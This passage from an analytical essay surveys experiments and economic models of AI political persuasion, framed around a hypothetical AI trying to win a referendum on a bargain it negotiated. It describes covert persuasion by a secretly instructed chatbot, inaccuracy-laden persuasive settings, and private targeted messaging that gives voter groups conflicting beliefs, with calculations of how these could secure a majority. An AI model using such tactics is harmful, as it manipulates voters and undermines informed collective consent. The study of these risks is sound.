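Giving the AI personal information about its listener added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear gain from interaction. That conflicts with the UK results, but Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect a difference of three points. An AI trying to win Nora's vote would apparently gain little from studying her, and would do better to give her a lot of facts about the bargain.

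An average shift of ten points out of 100 could change every opponent's vote or none. If the opponents of the bargain all rate it at 45, the shift takes them to 55 and they become supporters, but if they all rate it at 10, it takes them to 20 and they still vote no. The average shift is the same in both cases, so the experiments that count how many people change sides are more useful for a referendum.

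Opinions of candidates are harder to shift than opinions of policy, at least in the United States. Lin and colleagues (2025), whose work Vargiu and Nai describe, had people exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports 2,306 participants. On a 100-point scale, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points before the 2025 national elections. Opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs also shifted by ten points or more.

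One plausible reason for the difference is that Americans had already heard nearly everything about Trump, while few people in Massachusetts had a settled view on psychedelics. The bargain would start out more like the ballot measure, but after months of national argument about a permanent decision, it might become more like a presidential race, and the AI would probably find it harder to change people's minds than it had at first.

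### Facts and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinion most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

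However, only 81 percent of the claims across all conversations were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other strategies. They also estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, strategy and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

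That is six or seven inaccurate claims per person, compared with about one in the average condition. An AI that got Nora's yes this way would not have given her the balanced conversation, whatever its intentions. It might not have given her the false one either, since it may not have known which claims were wrong, like her brother with his hopeless statistical argument. But a company that chose the most persuasive settings after reading these results would know roughly how much misinformation came with them. Its conduct seems to fit Christiano's idea of objective manipulation well: starting a process that exploits flaws in people's reasoning, and welcoming the result.

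The inaccuracy may be only a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to remove the errors without making the model much less persuasive, but a developer who only cares about persuading people has little reason to do so.

### AI against skilled humans

Politicians already hire persuasive people, so an AI that only matched them would add little beyond more persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders directly in four experiments, in which the persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

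The AI was compared with four groups of people: ordinary online workers, the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 doorstep or street conversations. The debaters chose the issues themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The most persuasive people could win prizes of up to £1,000. On the 100-point scale, the AI beat the ordinary workers by 8.2 points, the top tournament performers by 5.6, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6.

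The researchers then invited the debaters back and let 43 of them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching cut the AI's lead to 4.1 points. Debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write replies of 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

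The AI presents more arguments than champion debaters do in the same 15 minutes, but it doesn't seem to have discovered any that they couldn't find. Even matching them matters for a referendum, because a country has very few champion debaters and the AI could hold a million conversations at their level at the same time.

The result most relevant to the bargain concerns people who initially opposed the stance. Of these, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans. The AI also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did when people could keep or donate a £1 bonus. Voting is a much bigger decision than donating a few pence, but the result is evidence against the idea that people were only giving polite survey answers.

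These experiments also offer discouraging evidence on a question that Kunievsky's model left open, whether bad bargains are harder to sell than good ones. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion, and people who had heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. However, nobody was there to contradict the AI in these conversations. A false claim about farm jobs might persuade people in private but fail once the farmers' union has replied to it. A false claim is also different from a bad policy, and it would be hard to test whether good policies are easier to sell, since people would have to agree beforehand on which ones are good.

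### How long it lasts

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked to the AI or to human persuaders five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 percent of its original size, and the humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to nothing measurable.

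A proposer that understood that persuasion fades would save its conversations for the last days before the vote. Human canvassers need weeks to cover a country, but an AI can talk to everyone in the same week. Alternatively, it could talk to each person repeatedly, as it did with Nora. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations on the same issue add up or only restore what has faded.

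Fading also makes it harder to claim that the public has consented to something permanent. If the 14 points gained by the AI faded after the vote as attitudes did in the follow-up, only about two would be left by the next year, and support for the bargain would be back at 42 percent. This is a rough estimate, because attitude points don't translate directly into votes, and people who have voted for something may stand by it more firmly than people who once rated it in a survey. If support did fade this way, the country would be bound for decades by a bargain that had majority support for only a few weeks.

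### When nobody asked to talk politics

All these conversations took place because researchers paid for them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when an ordinary assistant tries to persuade people alongside its usual work. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other standard features, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

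For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody. The chatbot could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. Two other groups used the normal chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

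Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted people's opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), a very small change compared with the usual difference between people. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no ballot. In that ballot, the hidden persuasion moved 1 percent of the vote, too little to distinguish from zero with this sample size, and the open conversation moved 21 percent.

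Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. Forty percent of the people with the secretly persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers, disappointed by the first five weeks, added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive remarks as those with the fewest, and their opinions moved no further. Passing remarks are also a weak form of persuasion. In a typical conversation, the secretly persuasive chatbot's sentences naming basic income came to about 54 words, compared with 212 for the openly persuasive chatbot.

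People given the persuasive version were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried harder to persuade people would presumably lose more customers.

The hidden remarks clearly count as manipulation under Susser and colleagues' account, discussed in the previous section, but they barely work. The open conversation persuaded people even though they could easily tell that this was its purpose. A proposer that wants votes therefore has a selfish reason to be open about its aim, but the experiments don't show a similar reason for it to be accurate.

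### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 give some idea of how many conversations a campaign gets when it doesn't pay people to take part. Campaigns used AI mostly for text messages. Usually a human writes the opening text and the AI takes over if the voter answers. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a partner at the texting company Vector Political said that 5 to 10 percent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 percent of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. By July his company had sent two and a half million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred messages. These figures come from the vendor and don't measure how many votes the conversations changed.

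The use of AI chatbots to text voters was still spreading in the last week. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who used them even though he is "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block data centres that lack local people's consent. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about and, in some cases, to try to change voters' minds.

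Voters also consulted chatbots themselves. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the day before the election that millions of Americans were getting election information from chatbots, and that the chatbots were making factual mistakes about voting and recommending candidates. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey. Still, politics is a small part of this use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, showing that in the last week of September about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent were requests for a recommendation on how to vote.

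### Could the AI win the referendum?

The AI needs to raise support for the bargain from 40 percent to 54 percent. Velez and colleagues measured a shift of 21 points per conversation, so a gain of 14 points would seem to require conversations with two thirds of all voters. But only 60 percent of voters oppose the bargain, and talking to the other 40 percent would gain nothing because they are already voting yes.

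A better calculation uses only the opponents. If the AI talks to a share r of them, and a share c of those switch to yes, the final yes vote in percent is

40 + 60 × r × c.

To win at all, r × c has to be more than one sixth. To reach 54 percent it has to be about 0.23. Some cases:

| What the AI does | Opponents who take part | Switch to yes, per 100 taking part | Final yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
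| Hidden remarks in an everyday assistant | All | 1 | 40.6% |
| Text messages, with one opponent in ten replying and then having a full conversation | 10% | 21 | 41.3% |
| Open conversation | Half | 21 | 46.3% |
| Open conversation | All | 21 | 52.6% |
| Open conversation a month before the vote, with 40% of the effect left | All | 8.4 | 45.0% |
| Open conversation, while an opposing AI talks to every supporter and does equally well | All | 21 | 44.2% |
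| Open conversation, at the highest conversion rate measured | Half | 48 | 54.4% |

At 21 points, the AI can win only by talking to nearly four fifths of its opponents just before the vote, and it can't reach 54 percent with one conversation each. It loses badly if it relies on hidden remarks.

Even the estimate that 21 in every hundred opponents switch may be too high. About three fifths of the people in that experiment started out in favour of basic income, so the AI mostly argued against a new policy. The researchers counted neutral answers as no, so a supporter who became unsure counted as a lost vote, while an opponent had to become a supporter to count as a gain. The open conversation also moved supporters almost twice as far as opponents (0.42 standard deviations against 0.22), though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. If the share who switch falls in proportion to this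 smaller effect, only about 13 in every hundred opponents switch, and the bargain gets less than 48 percent even if the AI talks to every opponent. It seems to be easier to talk people out of a big change than into one, so an opposing campaign with an equally good AI would do better than the table assumes.

The 48 percent from Hackenburg and colleagues is too high for a different reason. It includes people who would have switched sides when rating the policy a second time, even without any persuasion. The AI converted about 16.5 percentage points more of the opponents than the human persuaders did, and the humans presumably converted some too. So the AI itself probably converted between 16.5 and 48 percent of opponents. If every opponent took part, the yes vote would be 49.9 percent at the bottom of that range and 69 percent at the top. The result therefore depends more on which of the two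 good experiments is used than on most of the other assumptions.

Those other assumptions are large. The calculation supposes that everyone votes, that they vote as they would answer a survey, and that people who agree to talk are as persuadable as people who were paid to. It leaves out converts who persuade their friends, which would help the AI. It also allows only one conversation per person, while the AI with the bargain has months. If several evenings with Nora persuade people much better than one, the AI could win with fewer people, but we have no experiment showing that they do.

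### Getting the conversation

Sceptics think the most important column in the table is how many people take part. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is very unlikely to swing elections soon, because political views are hard to change, attention is scarce, and people find reasons to discount sources they distrust. Participants in the experiments were paid to listen, unlike voters. Hackenburg and colleagues made a similar point about their own results in 2025, calling people's willingness to sustain demanding political discussions a critical bottleneck. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably those most interested in politics, who tend to have the firmest opinions.

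The sceptics seem to be right about ordinary elections. A texting campaign that has a full conversation with one in ten opponents gains about one percentage point, and judging by the vendor's figures, the actual share of opponents reached would probably be lower.

A vote on the bargain would differ from an ordinary election, however, because the AI proposing the bargain also negotiated and wrote it on the country's behalf. A voter who wants to know how clause 12 affects her pension therefore has an obvious reason to ask the AI. A government could print an invitation to do so on every polling card. Voters would also care more about a permanent decision than about a seat in Congress, so more of them would accept the invitation. No experiment has tested an official invitation like this, and half the country might throw it away. But it wouldn't have to compete with advertisements for attention,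 as a campaign text does.

A proposer that also runs a popular assistant might not have to invite anyone to a conversation, because people would bring the assistant their questions about the referendum. It could answer each one by openly arguing for yes. The effect would depend on how often people asked. On Velez and colleagues' chatbot, 1,501 of about 202,500 conversations in the eight weeks concerned the midterms. Even if a different person had started each of those conversations, they would be fewer than half of the 3,160 participants, and many of them probably asked something simple, like where to vote. At 21 points per conversation, reaching half of the opponents would leave support for the bargain at about 46 percent. To win, the proposer would need the referendum to attract much more interest than the midterms did, or a conversion rate closer to 48 points.

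The AI might also be less persuasive if people know that it wrote the bargain. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. However, the open conversation about basic income still moved 21 percent of people, although they found it far more biased than others found a neutral chat. Distrust of the AI probably weakens its persuasion without preventing it. Distrust could weaken it much more for an AI that stands to gain a country's permanent agreement than for a chatbot in a survey about basic income that had no consequences for anyone.

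## How a persuader turns changed minds into a majority

The estimate for the referendum treated each conversation separately, with an opponent either switching or not after talking with the AI. But a persuader dealing with a whole electorate can also choose what evidence exists and who sees it. Economists have shown in models that this can win votes the persuader would lose if everyone knew all the facts. In Kunievsky's model, the proposer pays to shift opinion, while these models describe what voters see and what they conclude from it. The voters in them reason more carefully than most real people do, and the persuader can often win without saying anything false.

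### Choosing what to test

The basic idea is Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The persuader chooses a method for producing evidence. The voters know which method it chose, and they update their beliefs correctly using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

Suppose Nora thinks there is a one in three chance that the bargain would be good for her, and will vote yes if that chance reaches one half. The AI can commission a review. A perfect review would pass the bargain only if it was good, so Nora would vote yes a third of the time. The AI instead chooses a lenient review, which passes every good bargain and half of the bad ones. Out of 300 such bargains, 100 are good and 200 are bad. The review passes all 100 good ones and 100 of the bad ones, so a bargain that passes has a one half chance of being good.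 That meets Nora's threshold, so she votes yes whenever the bargain passes, which is two thirds of the time.

Nora knows the review is lenient and takes that into account, which limits how lenient the AI can make it. If the review passed 60 percent of bad bargains, a bargain that passed would have only a 45 percent chance of being good, and she would vote no. The AI also has to choose the review before it knows the result, and it can't hide a bad result afterwards. Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022), in *Social Media and Democracy*, suggest that a social media platform's algorithm works like this review, because the platform fixes in advance how it will select what people see.

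If Nora were the only voter, the lenient review couldn't make her worse off on average, because she could always ignore it and vote no. When a majority decides, the review can make her worse off, because voters it persuades can outvote her.

### A truthful study that harms every voter

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters. To apply it to the bargain, suppose the country has three regions with one vote each, and the bargain comes with a large factory. The region that gets the factory gains 1.1, and the other two lose 1 each because they help pay for it. Each region is equally likely to get the factory, so each region's average gain is (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3. Without further evidence, all three vote no.

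The AI commissions a public study that names one region that will not get the factory. If the two losing regions are equally likely to be named, each of the remaining two regions has an even chance of getting the factory, for an expected value of (1.1 − 1)/2 = +0.05.

| What the study shows | North | South | West | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.3, no | −0.3, no | −0.3, no | Fails 0 to 3 |
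| West won't get the factory | +0.05, yes | +0.05, yes | −1, no | Passes 2 to 1 |
| South won't get the factory | +0.05, yes | −1, no | +0.05, yes | Passes 2 to 1 |
| North won't get the factory | −1, no | +0.05, yes | +0.05, yes | Passes 2 to 1 |
| North will get the factory | +1.1, yes | −1, no | −1, no | Fails 1 to 2 |

The study ensures that the bargain passes, whatever the findings. Each region has a two in three chance of being in the majority, with an expected gain of 0.05, and a one in three chance of losing 1. The average is a loss of 0.3, so every region is worse off in expectation than if nobody had carried out the study.

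None of the accounts of manipulation discussed earlier fits this case well. Everyone sees the study, everyone knows why the AI commissioned it, and the two regions that vote yes make no mistake. The example also complicates the idea that Nora could approve the AI's methods before hearing its case. All three regions would have refused this study if asked beforehand, even though it is entirely truthful. Once it is out, though, the two hopeful regions don't want to know more, so voters who want a complete study have to insist on it before they see an incomplete one. If the two regions learned which of them would get the factory, the other would switch to no, the bargain would fail, and each would lose an expected gain of 0.05.

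A defender of the AI could reasonably blame the voters in this example. The hopeful regions accept a tiny expected gain for themselves at a large cost to the third, and the country as a whole loses 0.9 wherever the factory goes. They would vote no if they gave the other regions' losses even a tenth of the weight of their own. But a majority can also lose when all the voters want the same thing, as another of Alonso and Câmara's examples shows in roughly this form. A bargain could turn out good, disappointing or disastrous. If Ann, Ben and Carl knew which, they would all approve it only if it was good, but the study gives them partial information that makes them disagree. Ann dreads disaster but doesn't much mind disappointment, Ben would hate both about equally, and Carl doesn't much mind either. Sometimes the study rules out disaster but leaves a large chance of disappointment, which is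 enough to convince Ann and Carl. At other times it rules out disappointment but leaves a small chance of disaster, which is enough to convince Ben and Carl. Ann and Ben each break even on the findings that convince them and lose on the findings that convince the other.

In general, Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, a persuader that designs its evidence to win as often as possible never leaves a majority of voters better off on average than they would be without the evidence. If a majority did gain, the persuader could have made the evidence a little less informative, kept their votes and won more often. A majority is strictly worse off when the persuader must win over different majorities in different cases to win as often as possible, as it does with the factory.

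Their result under unanimity is the opposite. Every voter then has a veto, so the persuader has to satisfy all of them at once, and nobody ends up worse off on average. Alonso and Câmara use this to work out which voting rule people would choose if they knew a persuader was coming:

- If a simple majority would reject the proposal without new evidence, a majority of voters like unanimity at least as much as simple majority.
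- If the voters also rank the possible outcomes in the same order, a majority like any supermajority at least as much as simple majority.
- If the voters rank the outcomes in the same order and would all vote the same way once they knew the truth, every voter likes unanimity at least as much as any other rule.

This is because a higher threshold forces the persuader to supply better evidence. It can also block good proposals, which is why the results depend on these conditions. The bargain starts with 40 percent support, so it meets the condition about rejection. But no proposal gets a unanimous vote from millions of people, so the practical question for a referendum is how large a supermajority to require.

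The theorem assumes that voters learn only what the persuader's study shows, and that the persuader can order any study it likes. Real studies are cruder, and newspapers would commission their own. Still, the factory example shows that voters who reason well and hear no lies can approve a bargain that is bad for them. Defenders of the referendum often assume that such voters would turn it down.

### Different truths for different voters

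The message in the study was public, so every voter saw it and knew that others saw it. An AI that talks to people individually can also send private messages, seen only by the voter or group they were written for. Campaigns did this long before AI. In 1960, John F. Kennedy's campaign used African American churches to distribute two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights.

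Titova's *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) shows how private messages can win a vote that no public message could. To adapt her main example, suppose voters don't know how the bargain will change immigration. They think every number on a scale from −1 (far less) to 1 (far more) is equally likely, with 0 meaning no change. Cautious voters would like slightly less immigration, at −0.2, and open voters would like moderately more, at 0.4. The AI knows the true number, x, and needs both groups' votes to win.

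Voters dislike an outcome in proportion to the square of its distance from the one they want. Compared with no change, someone whose ideal is v therefore gains

v² − (v − x)² = 2vx − x².

Since x² is never negative, a voter can gain on average only if she expects x to be on her own side of zero. So to gain, a cautious voter has to expect less immigration and an open voter has to expect more. If all voters hear the same message, they have the same expectation and at most one group votes yes, so no public message can win, however the AI words it.

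The AI privately tells the cautious voters whether x is between −0.4 and 0.2, and the open voters whether it is between −0.4 and 0.8. If the answer is yes, the cautious voters expect x to be −0.1 and x² to be 0.04, so their expected gain is 2(−0.2)(−0.1) − 0.04 = 0. Open voters who hear yes expect x to be 0.2 and x² to be 0.16, so their expected gain is 2(0.4)(0.2) − 0.16 = 0. The model assumes that people who expect to break even vote yes, so both groups support the bargain whenever x is between −0.4 and 0.2. That range covers 0.6 units of a 2-unit scale, so the AI wins 30 percent of the time.

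Everything the AI said was true. But if x is 0.1, the cautious voters have voted for more immigration, which they didn't want, and if x is −0.3, the open voters have voted for less. Because the groups want to move in opposite directions, whenever the bargain passes it leaves one of them worse off than no change would, unless x is exactly zero. The open voters do especially badly. The AI's message left them hoping for values of x as high as 0.8, but the cautious voters block everything above 0.2. When the bargain passes, the open voters' average gain is 2(0.4)(−0.1) − 0.04 = −0.12.

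Polarization helps the persuader. If the open voters' ideal moves from 0.4 to 0.5, the AI's chance of winning rises to about 34 percent, because people who are unhappier with the status quo will accept a vaguer promise of change.

This is the selective conversation from earlier, held with two groups at once, and it raises a problem for collective consent that didn't arise with Nora alone. The two groups have different factual descriptions of what they are voting on. This differs from supporting the same law for different reasons, which is common and which nobody thinks invalidates a vote. If a person has to understand what she is authorizing, it isn't clear that this majority has authorized any one thing. A defender could answer that both groups voted for the same text, knew that the number was uncertain and accepted the risk. But the risk the open voters accepted included numbers they liked,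 and they never had a chance of getting most of those numbers.

In Titova's model, the AI wins only because voters can trust that its statements are true. If it could say anything unchecked, a cautious voter would assume that it promised everyone whatever they wanted, and private messages would not help it win. Fact-checking therefore makes this strategy possible rather than protecting voters from it. Real people may be less suspicious. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, so a real persuader might not need to be truthful to win this way.

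### What publishing the messages would do

Titova thinks the best remedy is to publicize every message the campaign sends. If everyone knew what the AI had told both groups, they would all know that x was between −0.4 and 0.2 and would expect it to be −0.1, so the open voters would vote no. The AI won its majority by leading the groups to believe different things, and the earlier argument shows that no majority is possible once they share a belief.

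Publication only helps if it happens before the vote. Facebook released 1,433 of the Vote Leave campaign's targeted advertisements to a parliamentary committee in July 2018, two years after the Brexit referendum, as Titova noted in a 2024 version of the same paper. Conversations would also be much harder to publish than advertisements. A voter could look through a few hundred advertisements but not millions of conversations, most of which would contain personal details.

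Even if the AI had to say everything in public, it could still commission the factory study. Titova's model has only two directions, so any public message that pleases one side displeases the other. In the factory example, any of three regions could lose, and a public message can unite any two against the third. Making every message public prevents the persuader from gaining by telling people different things, but it doesn't guarantee that voters will be better off.

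A laboratory experiment gives another reason not to rely on publicity alone. In *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness* (van Gils, Müller and Prüfer, 2026), some participants played an interest group that knew a fact the voters didn't and could tell them the truth or lie. When the group had to send everyone the same message but voters didn't know its interests, they made worse decisions in cases where the group probably wanted the efficient outcome. Voters decided better when they knew the group's interests, but the group could still manipulate the vote unless its messages were also public. Titova's model and Alonso and Câmara's leave out this difficulty because their voters know exactly what the persuader wants.

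### Why large electorates should be hard to fool

The voters in the examples so far had no information of their own. Real voters have some, which should help a lot when there are many of them. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose one of two options is better for everyone, and each voter independently has a better than even chance of picking it. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If 1,001 voters are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time. Independence is essential because mistakes that voters share don't cancel out.

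Gradwohl and colleagues show that an AI offering a bad bargain could still win a vote among a million people who each know something about it, even though this reasoning suggests it would probably lose. In a version of their example, a platform shows each voter one accurate story about the bargain. If the bargain is good, every voter sees a favourable story. If it is bad, each voter has a 30 percent chance of seeing an unfavourable story and otherwise sees a favourable one. The voters know this rule.

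Anyone who sees an unfavourable story can be sure that the bargain is bad. A voter who sees a favourable story weighs it against her own information, which is right 55 percent of the time. If her information suggested that the bargain was good, she now thinks there is a 64 percent chance that it is. If it suggested that the bargain was bad, she still thinks there is a 54 percent chance that it is good. She votes yes in both cases. So when the bargain is bad, about 70 percent of people vote for it, and in a large electorate it is practically certain to pass. A single voter deciding alone would reject a bad bargain 30 percent of the time. So would an electorate in which everyone saw the same story, which makes a public story less effective for the platform.

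Counting the stories might not reveal the platform's bias towards yes. Gradwohl and colleagues give another rule that works at least as well, under which a good bargain gets favourable stories 53 percent of the time and a bad one gets unfavourable stories 57 percent of the time. Over both cases, slightly more of the stories are unfavourable, so an auditor might conclude that the platform leaned towards no. But the unfavourable stories are such weak evidence that people whose own information favours the bargain still vote yes. Only people with both an unfavourable story and unfavourable information vote no. They make up about 31 percent of voters when the bargain is bad and 21 percent when it is good, so it passes in both cases.

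Gradwohl and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can change the result if each voter's own information is right more than about 71 percent of the time (the exact figure is √2/2). Few people could judge a complicated international bargain that reliably, but many could judge a familiar question that well. It therefore matters how much the public knew before the campaign, as well as how honest the campaign was.

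### Voters who ask when their vote would matter

All these voters go by their own information and vote for whatever looks better. A more strategic voter might notice that her vote changes the result only if everyone else is tied, and consider what she could infer about the bargain from a tie. In Titova's model, this reasoning lets voters resist manipulation. With one cautious and one open voter who care only about the result, each knows that her yes matters only if the other also says yes. The open voter then realizes that x must be at most 0.2 and expects to lose 0.12. When their votes matter, the two voters share the same belief, so they can't both want the bargain, and the AI never wins.

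Strategic voters also do well in large elections without a persuader. Under a modern version of the jury theorem, as the electorate grows, the result becomes the one voters would have chosen if everyone knew the facts, even if they disagree about how much proof they need and each side has firm supporters. Heese and Lauermann (2024), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, show that public messages can't change this. A public message shifts everyone's starting belief, but unless it settles the question, people still have their own information, and the vote still combines it correctly. Private messages don't work either if the persuader draws them independently for each voter, given whether the bargain is good. So the platform's stories would not change the result in a large electorate of strategic voters.

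But if the private messages are correlated, so that what one voter gets depends partly on what others get, the persuader can make any result it likes possible, even one in which voters approve bad bargains and reject good ones. Heese and Lauermann prove that each such result occurs in some equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which nobody could do better by voting differently while everyone else's votes stay the same.

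They illustrate it with 199 voters who begin by thinking there is a 40 percent chance that the bargain is good, and who each have a private clue that is right 60 percent of the time. In terms of cards that the AI sends to voters, the method works like this:

1. In 98 cases out of 99, the AI sends everyone a card, whether the bargain is good or bad.
2. In the remaining case it sends almost no cards. If the bargain is good, each voter has about a one in 10,000 chance of getting one. If it is bad, nobody gets one.
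3. A voter who gets a card learns almost nothing from it directly, since nearly everybody usually gets one.
4. She then asks when her vote would decide the result. If everyone has a card, and people with cards mostly vote yes, the bargain wins easily and a tie is extremely unlikely. If almost nobody has one, people rely on their clues, the vote is much closer and a tie is far more likely.
5. So if her vote decides the result, she is almost certainly one of the very few people with a card. The AI sends out those few cards only when the bargain is good, so she votes yes.
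6. Every strategic voter with a card reasons in this way. When everyone has a card, they nearly all vote yes, and the bargain passes easily even if it is bad. This also makes step 4 correct.

The chance that the AI sends few cards and a particular voter gets one is only about one in a million. But a tie is billions of times more likely when few people have cards than when everyone does, so a voter who supposes that there is a tie should conclude that few people have cards. In Heese and Lauermann's example, 40 percent of the voters don't reason strategically, and the bargain still passes about 99 percent of the time. If all the voters are strategic and the AI has a slightly richer set of messages, 11 voters are enough for the bargain to pass at least 93 percent of the time.

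The AI needs very little information about the voters, because the same method works for a wide range of preferences and clues. This fits the finding that personal information adds little to an AI's persuasiveness, though the reasons are quite different. In a large electorate, the method works even if the AI has only a small chance of being bound by its announced rule and can otherwise send any message.

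However, the same messages also allow an equilibrium in which voters get the right answer, and the theory doesn't predict which one people would end up in. The manipulated equilibrium is still worth taking seriously, because Heese and Lauermann think it is in some ways the more natural one. If people with cards start out expecting the others simply to follow their own information, their best response is already close to how they vote in the manipulated equilibrium.

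Whether it helps to think about being decisive therefore depends on what the persuader is doing.

| The persuader's method | Voters who go by their own information | Voters who ask when their vote would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Titova's two private ranges | Wins 30% of the time | Never wins, with two voters |
| Gradwohl and colleagues' separate stories | Wins every time in a large electorate, if people's own information is right no more than 71% of the time | No effect in a large electorate |
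| Heese and Lauermann's correlated cards | Almost no effect | Can win almost every time |

For a referendum, the column about people who go by their own information is probably more realistic. With millions of voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is practically zero, and Gradwohl and colleagues cite studies in which most voters were not strategic. Titova likewise expects targeting to work best in large elections, where people vote to express support for a side. It is hard to imagine Nora voting yes because of what a tie would imply about other people's messages. Members of a parliament voting on whether to ratify the bargain might well reason this way, so the AI could need different methods for them.

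Heese and Lauermann's result may still be relevant to ordinary voters. In their scheme, people are unsure how good everyone else's information is, as most people are when they see a doubtful post online and wonder how many others believed it. Heese and Lauermann suggest that the most effective manipulation may be to create doubt about the quality of the news and about how others will take it, rather than slant all of it in one direction.

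### Rivals and neighbours

These models have only one persuader. In the factory example, an opponent who found out where the factory was going could announce it, and the two losing regions would vote the bargain down. An opponent of the immigration scheme could tell the open voters that x was below 0.2. Titova expects that if both sides could target voters equally well, all the information would probably come out. If the other side can only answer in public while the AI persuades in private, the AI can still give different groups different beliefs. Opponents would need comparable technology and data about voters, as well as knowledge of the facts. The facts may be the hardest to get, since the AI negotiated the bargain and may be the only party that understands all of it.

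The models also assume that voters don't compare what they have heard, and some of the schemes are fragile if they do. In the platform example, 30 percent of voters see an unfavourable story when the bargain is bad, and the story proves to them that it is bad. If everyone compared stories with just one other person, 51 percent of voters would see the proof or hear about it, and the bargain would fail. If they compared in groups of six, 88 percent would. The immigration scheme also fails if the open voters talk to cautious ones, since an open voter who learns that x is at most 0.2 no longer wants the bargain.

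A persuader that expected such talk would change its method, for instance by using the weaker stories, none of which proves anything by itself. People may also be less candid than these calculations assume. Heese and Lauermann point out that people who want different results have reason to be selective in what they tell one another, so discussion might limit the persuader without defeating it. Talk does not help in the factory case, because the study was public and people have nothing left to compare.

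So voters can protect themselves from some of these methods by talking to one another, but only if they know there is something to compare. Two people who saw the same television advertisement each know what the other saw, whereas a voter who talks privately with the AI doesn't know what it told her neighbour unless one of them brings it up.

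## Persuading people one by one and deliberating in public

Suppose the AI has the same balanced conversation with every voter that it had with Nora, instead of trying to win by telling different voters different things, and the bargain still passes by 54 to 46. No individual voter it persuaded has much to complain about. But the voters have talked only to the AI and not to one another, and many political philosophers would say that the public hasn't discussed the bargain at all.

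### What voters miss by talking only to the AI

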